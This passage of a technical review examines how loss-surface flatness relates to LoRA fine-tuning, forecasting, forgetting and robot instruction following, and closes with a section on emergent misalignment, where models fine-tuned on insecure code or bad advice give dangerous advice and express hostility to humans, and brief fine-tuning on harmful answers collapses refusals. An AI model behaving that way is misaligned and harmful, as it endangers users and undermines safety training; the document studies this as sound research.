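$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,L(W+BA+\varepsilon)$$

Here $W$ contains the pretrained weights and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, which is larger for units with larger weights. When the noise is small, the added loss depends on the curvature, so the method penalises sharp regions. It needs only one gradient calculation per step. Fine-tuning Llama 2-7B with it on mathematics problems took 7 hours and 33 minutes, 11 minutes longer than ordinary LoRA.

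The model's accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.1 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Smaller models gained less, with T5 improving by about half a point on average across five language tasks. For a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the gain grew from 1.4 points on slightly corrupted images to 3.6 on severely corrupted ones.

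It is not obvious why curvature in directions that LoRA cannot change should matter. In Takeuchi's argument, the gap comes from errors that training introduces into the weights, and LoRA introduces none in those directions. The shift argument is less restrictive, because the test minimum could lie in any direction from the training minimum. Li and colleagues compared the two choices directly on T5, using both their random noise and SAM:

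| Method | Where it seeks flatness | CoLA accuracy | MRPC accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | – | 82.87% | 88.56% | 1× |
| SAM | LoRA matrices | 83.31% | 88.98% | 2× |
| SAM | All weights | 83.67% | 89.26% | 2× |
| Random noise | LoRA matrices | 83.19% | 88.81% | 1× |
| Random noise | All weights | 83.61% | 89.59% | 1× |

Seeking flatness in all the weights did better each time, but only by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The three runs of each method varied by about that much, and on MRPC's development set the difference amounts to one to three sentence pairs.

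These experiments also do not isolate the effect of flatness. Li and colleagues plot a flatter loss surface for CLIP on CIFAR-100, but they neither test whether the runs that became flatter improved more nor compare models at equal loss. Noise in the weights can also make a network's features more robust and discourage it from memorising examples, and either effect could explain the larger gains on corrupted images.

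In *EFlat-LoRA*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use SAM instead of random noise. They estimate the steepest uphill step in the full space of weights and convert it into a change to one LoRA matrix. To avoid SAM's second gradient calculation, they reuse a running average of earlier steps. On eight language tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 89.4 with EFlat-LoRA, compared with 88.4 with ordinary LoRA and 88.9 with full fine-tuning.

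The two comparison figures come from other papers, so small differences in training could account for part of the gain. CoLA alone contributes more than two fifths of the improvement over LoRA. For Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that handles images and text, the benefit depended on the size $\rho$ of the uphill step:

| Method | ScienceQA accuracy | VizWiz accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 90.1% | 50.7% |
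| $\rho=0.05$ | 90.0% | 51.7% |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 90.0% | 50.6% |
| $\rho=0.2$ | 91.6% | 51.0% |
| $\rho=0.6$ | 89.6% | 50.0% |

Only three of the eight results with the new method beat ordinary LoRA, and the best setting differs between the datasets. Deng and colleagues conclude that LoRA's generalisation is closely related to sharpness, but they report only scores, training time and memory for their main experiments. Without sharpness measurements, it is unclear from these results why the method sometimes helps.

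In *5% > 100%*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the idea more selectively, to LoRA and to methods that train a few added input vectors. They observe that most of the trained weights have gradients close to zero, and they flatten the loss only along the 5% with the largest gradients. They treat a large gradient as a sign of sharpness because a small change to that weight has a large effect on the loss.

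However, a gradient measures slope, which can be a poor guide to curvature. The losses $50w^2$ and $0.5w^2$ have curvatures of 100 and 1, but both have a gradient of zero at the minimum. Both also have a gradient of 1 if the first weight is 0.01 from its minimum and the second is 1 away. The method may therefore select weights that training has not finished adjusting. An improvement would show that treating these weights differently helps, but not that they lie in the sharpest directions.

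### A forecast that uses flatness

Flatness may be more useful for predicting which fine-tuning runs will go wrong. *TuneAhead* predicts a model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 14 features of the dataset and 10 features of a 100-step trial run. One of the trial-run features is flatness, measured by adding random noise to the weights. The predictor is based on more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 370 held-out runs, its typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95% of its predictions were within 3 points of the true score.

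Flatness and the stability of the loss during the trial were among the features that most influenced the predictions. But this influence describes how the predictor uses its inputs, and flatness could be a proxy for something else. The developers deliberately varied the dataset sizes and added wrong labels to some datasets. Bad data or an unstable learning rate could sharpen the early loss surface and also lower the final score.

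The comparisons with simpler predictors give little sign that flatness was essential:

| Information used | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dataset features only | 3.50 |
| All ten trial-run features | 3.38 |
| Speed at which the loss fell in the trial run | 3.33 |
| Dataset and trial-run features together | 1.47 |

Using all ten trial-run features, including flatness, was no better than using only the speed at which the loss fell. Flatness might still help when combined with the dataset features, but the reported tests only removed whole groups of features, never flatness alone.

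In one example, the predictor correctly forecast a failure and attributed it to an unstable loss, a sharp region, duplicated examples and outliers. The developers lowered the learning rate, changed the optimiser's settings and cleaned the data, and the final score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. Flatness was useful here as one of several warning signs, but the developers changed too many things at once to show that the sharp region had caused the failure.

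The result may differ from Baseten's because the two studies compared different kinds of runs. Baseten's customer datasets were clean, and only the learning rate and batch size changed within each recipe. The *TuneAhead* runs used data ranging from good to heavily damaged, so there were much larger differences to detect using flatness. Repeating the forecast on clean datasets, with and without flatness, would show whether flatness can also help choose between runs that are all reasonably good.

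## What fine-tuning changes outside its own data

Developers usually expect a fine-tuned model to keep the abilities it had before. They can test this by using the data behind those abilities as the held-out set. Fine-tuning does nothing to keep the loss on this set low. Qwen3-8B lost more than half of its general instruction-following score when O'Neill and colleagues trained it on support answers for eight epochs instead of two.

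Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the loss of old abilities with the quadratic formula from the shift argument. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, and $H_{\text{pre}}$ is the Hessian of the pretraining loss at the starting weights, then

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}})-L_{\text{pre}}(\theta_{\text{pretrained}})\approx\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta^{T}H_{\text{pre}}\,\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

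The increase depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature $\kappa$ of the pretraining loss in that direction. It does not depend on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which can be much lower. In the two-weight regression, for example, new inputs made the loss a hundred times steeper in the same direction.

Watts and colleagues tested the formula's main implication by making the pretraining surface flatter. They pretrained small language models with either AdamW or SAM and fine-tuned each on five datasets with many learning rates. They compared models at the same fine-tuning loss, because a model that learns less of the new task usually forgets less. When a model with 60 million weights was fine-tuned on computer code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 if pretrained with SAM, although the SAM model was similar or slightly worse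 before fine-tuning. Using a higher peak learning rate in pretraining, or lowering the rate over a shorter period at the end, also reduced forgetting. Earlier work links both to flatter regions, so flatness is a more plausible cause of the reduced forgetting than some side effect of SAM.

They also applied SAM briefly to OLMo-2-1B, a larger model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on mathematics, its scores on general benchmarks fell 31% less than with the standard recipe. These results support the value of a flat loss on the earlier training data, but they don't show what a flat loss on the fine-tuning data implies.

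### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how far a model's weights can move before it loses particular abilities. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights on general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and refusing harmful requests (AdvBench).

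They started from the weights $\theta$ and scored the model at $\theta+\alpha\delta$ for increasing values of $\alpha$, choosing the direction $\delta$ in three ways:

- **Random.** Each entry of $\delta$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In a model with $d$ weights, $\delta$ has a length of about $\sqrt d$, or 84,000 for 7 billion weights.
- **Worst-case.** An optimiser searches for the direction that damages the model most, and Chen and colleagues rescale it to the same length.
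- **Fine-tuning.** The direction runs from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, again rescaled to the same length.

Because of the rescaling, the same $\alpha$ means the same distance in all three plots. For example, $\alpha=0.003$ is a distance of about 251.

Along a random direction, Qwen2.5-7B's scores on safety, mathematics and general knowledge did not change up to at least $\alpha=0.001$. Its programming score fell slowly at first, from 88% to 80% at 0.003 and 74% at 0.004, then dropped to 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues call the level region a basin. The basin was almost absent in a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and nearly twice as wide in the 32-billion model as in the 7-billion one. Along the worst-case direction, every ability had collapsed by the first step they plotted.

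This basin is flat in the score but not in the loss. When Chen and colleagues used a test based on the probabilities of the answers, the surface curved smoothly, with no level floor. Part of the flatness therefore comes from counting answers as right or wrong, which hides changes in confidence. But the model continued to refuse a harmful request inside the basin even as its wording changed, so the stability goes beyond repeating the same tokens.

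### When the new data differ from the old

Chen and colleagues plotted the landscape along the fine-tuning direction for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The first was the official long-context version, which they used as an example of training on data similar to the original training data. The second was trained for one epoch on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the third for ten steps on harmful answers.

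| Fine-tuning | Distance moved | Scores along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Official long-context version | 152 | Basin much like the random one |
| Alpaca | 0.25 or 3.1, depending on the learning rate | Narrower and steeper basin |
| Harmful answers | 0.07 | Safety collapses early, other abilities stay level |

The basin narrowed when the new data came from a different source, but the plots mostly cover weights that fine-tuning never reached. The Alpaca model at a distance of 3.1 corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.00004$, less than a tenth of the first step in the random-direction measurements. A wide basin along the extended line cannot show what happened so close to the start, and even small changes to the weights can do damage. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result in which one epoch on Alpaca raised Llama 2-7B's share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. The third row is also a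 weak test of generalisation because the harmful training examples and the safety test both came from AdvBench.

A second experiment gives losses at matched distances. Chen and colleagues pretrained a model with 127 million weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using several optimisers. One was their own method, GO, which adds random noise to all the weights at each training step, as Flat-LoRA does. They then fine-tuned each model on four datasets and measured the loss on OpenWebText. The fine-tuned models in this table are all about 2.3 from their starting weights, while the random noise moves them 100 times as far:

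| Change to the weights | AdamW | SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | GO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.11 |
| Random noise, 100 times as far | 3.68 | 3.47 | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 3.64 | 6.89 | 3.68 |
| Fine-tuning on C4 (web pages) | 7.13 | 7.67 | 4.55 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 5.99 | 6.85 | 3.56 |
| Fine-tuning on code | 7.00 | 7.25 | 3.71 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models forget more when the new data differ more from the old, but the table supports this poorly. C4 is ordinary web text, like OpenWebText, yet it caused more forgetting than mathematics or code with all three optimisers. Chen and colleagues also treat the damage from random noise as an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on C4 with AdamW damaged the model far more than noise did, even though it moved the weights only a hundredth as far. Fine-tuning directions are much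 steeper than random ones on the old data's loss surface.

GO greatly reduced forgetting on three of the four datasets and learned Alpaca about as fast as AdamW. But tolerance of noise did not reliably predict forgetting. The SAM model in the table withstood noise better than the AdamW model, yet forgot more on all four datasets. A stronger SAM setting, $\rho=1$, reduced forgetting on C4, mathematics and code. These results are compatible with those of Watts and colleagues, who compared models at equal fine-tuning loss instead of equal distance, but they show that the measured benefit of flatness depends on which of the two is held fixed.

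### What the size of a basin guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on forgetting that holds for every direction, including the worst. Add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight, and let $p$ be the model's average score under that noise. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $r$, the average score of the fine-tuned model under the same noise is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

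where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The argument treats the noisy copies of the original model and of the fine-tuned one as two clouds in weight space. If the clouds mostly overlap, their average scores cannot differ much.

For Qwen2.5-7B on the safety test, $p$ is at least 0.9 at $\sigma=0.003$. The guaranteed score is then 0.61 after a move of 0.003, but only 0.02 after a move of 0.01. It falls this quickly because the overlap depends only on the noise along the direction of the move, which has a standard deviation of 0.003. The total length of the noise is about 251 because it combines 7 billion such directions.

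Even the ten-step run on harmful answers moved the model by 0.07, a distance at which the guaranteed score is practically zero. Chen and colleagues accept that normal fine-tuning leaves the guaranteed region, but argue that it stays inside the much larger random basin. In one of their own examples, however, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model moved it by 359, beyond the radius of 251 that they use for the basin. Staying inside that radius also gives little protection unless the direction of fine-tuning resembles a random one.

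### A nearly flat path through the fine-tuning loss

A model can also move along its fine-tuning direction while its fine-tuning loss changes very little. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plots the loss around Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned on M23K, a set of about 23,000 medical questions with worked reasoning. The surface was a shallow parabola around both models, with low curvature along the line between them.

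This flatness was a problem for Jin and colleagues, who wanted to select a small but varied training set. They needed to find examples that would push the weights in similar ways, so that they could avoid choosing too many of the same kind. Near the two models, the losses of individual examples changed too little to separate them. They therefore continued past the fine-tuned model in the same direction:

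1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the direction $v$.
2. Take several steps along $v$, with some random variation, until the average loss has risen to about three times its original value.
3. Record each example's loss at every step, using only the first 1,000 tokens of its reasoning.
4. Group examples whose losses rise in similar ways, and choose some from each group.

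The average was flat even though the examples depend on the weights differently, and the examples were much easier to tell apart further out. Leaving out this grouping step lowered the average accuracy on ten medical tests from 56.5% to 55.3%, so the differences probably contain some useful information.

Jin and colleagues also prove that two examples with similar losses at every step have similar gradients along $v$, but the bound is loose. If $G$ is the largest gradient the theorem allows, the bound stays above $0.7G$ even when the two examples have identical losses. The accuracy results therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

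The plot shows that fine-tuning loss can stay low and flat along the whole training path. It doesn't measure the model's other abilities, and the formula for forgetting gives no reason to expect them to be equally stable along that path.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

In robot control, by contrast, fine-tuning for flatness helped preserve an earlier ability. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang and Bisk, 2026) studied π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its developers built it on a model pretrained on images and text, so it already connects many words with the objects they name.

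Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can weaken this connection. If every demonstration in a scene shows the robot picking up the cream cheese, the model can fit the data without using the instruction. It then picks up the cream cheese even when asked for the butter in the same scene. A model that follows instructions and one that only recognises the scene can reach the same training loss, just as a model could score almost as well on MNLI by relying on word overlap as by understanding the sentences.

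Zhang and Bisk fine-tuned π0.5 on 40 simulated tasks and tested it on 138 others that paired familiar scenes with new instructions. They compared SAM with several standard ways of limiting changes to a model, using the same data and learning-rate schedule for all of them. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance, divided by one plus the loss and multiplied by 100.

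| Fine-tuning method | Sharpness | LIBERO-PRO | LangGap | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.032 | 29.7% | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Low learning rate | 0.022 | 35.6% | 33.2% | 48.5% |
| Low learning rate and weight decay | 0.021 | 37.7% | 34.4% | 48.7% |
| Low learning rate and weight averaging | 0.015 | 34.6% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| Low learning rate and SAM | 0.010 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| Low learning rate, averaging and SAM | 0.012 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 53.3% |

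The last three columns give success rates on three sets of new instructions. Zhang and Bisk report gains of 16, 13.7 and 28.7 percentage points over the default fine-tuned model. Much of the improvement comes from the lower learning rate. With the learning rate held fixed, SAM alone added 6.6, 2.3 and 2.9 points, and combining it with weight averaging added 8.0, 5.0 and 4.8.

These smaller gains are still good evidence that seeking flatness can help. They occurred on all three sets, and SAM's success rate on the original tasks was only 1.1 points below the default model's 96.9%. LoRA lost 8.1 points there and also followed new instructions less well. SAM also did better than the default model, methods that steer the model towards the instruction while it runs, and methods that add more varied training data.

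Sharpness did not fully determine the ranking, however. Weight averaging without SAM made the model flatter but lowered its success on two of the three sets. Combining averaging with SAM gave the best results on all three, although the model was slightly sharper than with SAM alone. Zhang and Bisk also found that most of the sharpness was in the part of the network that produces movements. Applying SAM only to that part raised success on LIBERO-PRO to about 37%, compared with 42.2% for the whole model, so reducing the sharpest curvature did not give the full gain.

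A real-robot experiment used 50 demonstrations for each of five arrangements of household objects, with the same object picked up in every demonstration of a given arrangement. When asked for a different object, the robot succeeded in 13.8% of attempts after standard fine-tuning and 36.3% after fine-tuning with SAM.

SAM may have helped because a model that depends on one visual cue is more fragile than one that also uses the instruction, but the experiments do not isolate this mechanism. The result also does not hold for every kind of fine-tuning. Flatter CLIP models tended to do worse on shifted images, and flatness was only loosely related to general instruction following in Qwen models.

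### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on harmful data from one narrow area can make a language model behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training models to write code with hidden security flaws. On unrelated questions, the models sometimes gave dangerous advice or expressed hostility to humans. Models trained on safe answers to the same programming requests did not behave this way.

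Fine-tuning affects a model's answers to some questions outside its training data more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had other language models score how harmless a Qwen model's answers were, from 0 to 100. After the model was trained on insecure code, its average score fell from 97 to 80 on a question about making a quick buck, but only from 99.9 to 99.0 on a question about guests for a dinner party.

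Chen and colleagues looked for a geometric explanation by moving Qwen2.5-7B's weights along the fine-tuning gradients for insecure and secure code. The MMLU basin was about equally wide in both directions, but the basin on AdvBench, a safety test, was much narrower along the insecure direction than along the secure one. A model could therefore leave its safety basin while remaining in its general-knowledge basin, becoming harmful but still capable. This fits the pattern, although AdvBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, not how it answers innocent questions.

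Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose a reason why fine-tuning finds such directions even when the first step avoids them. They argue that safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can turn training towards them. A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let safety depend only on $v$, with a safety loss of $50v^2$, and let the fine-tuning loss near the start be

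$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}}=-u\,(1+0.1v)$$

At $u=v=0$, the gradient points only along $u$, so the first step does not affect safety. As $u$ grows, the gradient also gains a component along $v$. After a short training time $t$, $u$ is about $t$ and $v$ is about $0.05t^2$, so the safety loss is about $0.125t^4$, or 0.125 at $t=1$ and 2 at $t=2$. Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the loss of safety grows at least as fast as $t^4$ early in training.

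If the fine-tuning loss were $-u$, with no curvature, $v$ would never move. A flat fine-tuning loss can therefore protect other abilities from this mechanism. But in the example, a curvature of only 0.1 still does harm because the safety loss has a curvature of 100. A fine-tuning loss that looks flat when considered alone may not be flat enough to prevent this. Flatness also gives no protection when the first step points in a harmful direction.

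Springer and colleagues tested part of this theory on two small language models. They calculated an overlap score, $\Delta^{T}F\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information for safe answers. After full fine-tuning, the scores for risky financial advice and bad medical advice were similar to those for openly harmful data and much higher than those for ordinary datasets. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relation to harmful answers. The score also grows with the length of $\Delta$, so some of the differences may reflect how far the models moved. These comparisons support the link between safety and a few sharp directions but do not test the fourth-power law.

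### Lower training loss, worse behaviour elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues asked whether training loss predicts how harmful a model becomes outside its fine-tuning data. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on data that included insecure code, risky financial advice and bad medical advice. In most cases, the models' answers to unrelated questions became more harmful as training loss fell, roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss.

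They then looked for a run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well without becoming broadly harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training. Some schedules lowered it smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles, which might move the weights into a different valley. They tried 29 schedules, according to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

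For every pair of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better score, they calculated the difference in score. The largest such difference would be big if some schedule had found a better solution. This table shows the results for the harmlessness score:

| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest difference | Correlation between training loss and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 17.0 | 0.83 |
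| General user questions | 24 | 18.8 | 0.30 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Harmful requests | 24 | 15.7 | 0.45 |
| Harmful requests | 320 | 2.1 | 0.75 |

The positive correlations mean that runs with higher training loss were less harmful. The large differences on 24 questions are probably noise, because the measure is the difference for the most extreme of up to 406 pairs. If noise were the only cause, going from 24 to 320 questions should shrink the difference from 15.7 to about 4.3, but it shrank to 2.1. Zhang and colleagues found no schedule that clearly combined similar or lower training loss with better behaviour.

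Such a solution may still exist, even though this search did not find one. Every run used the same model, data and fine-tuning method, and the schedules may all have led to the same valley. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the runs could have reached different minima that all produce emergent misalignment. They did not measure sharpness, so we cannot tell from their results whether runs that reached flatter minima were more or less harmful.

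A model could fit the financial examples in at least two ways, by learning to give bad advice only about finance or by learning to give bad advice in general. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), which found the general solution much easier to reach, judged by measures of efficiency and stability. If stability here means that the loss rises less when the weights change, the general, misaligned solution is the flatter one. Fine-tuning for flatness could then favour the broader harm, although it helped the robots keep following their instructions.
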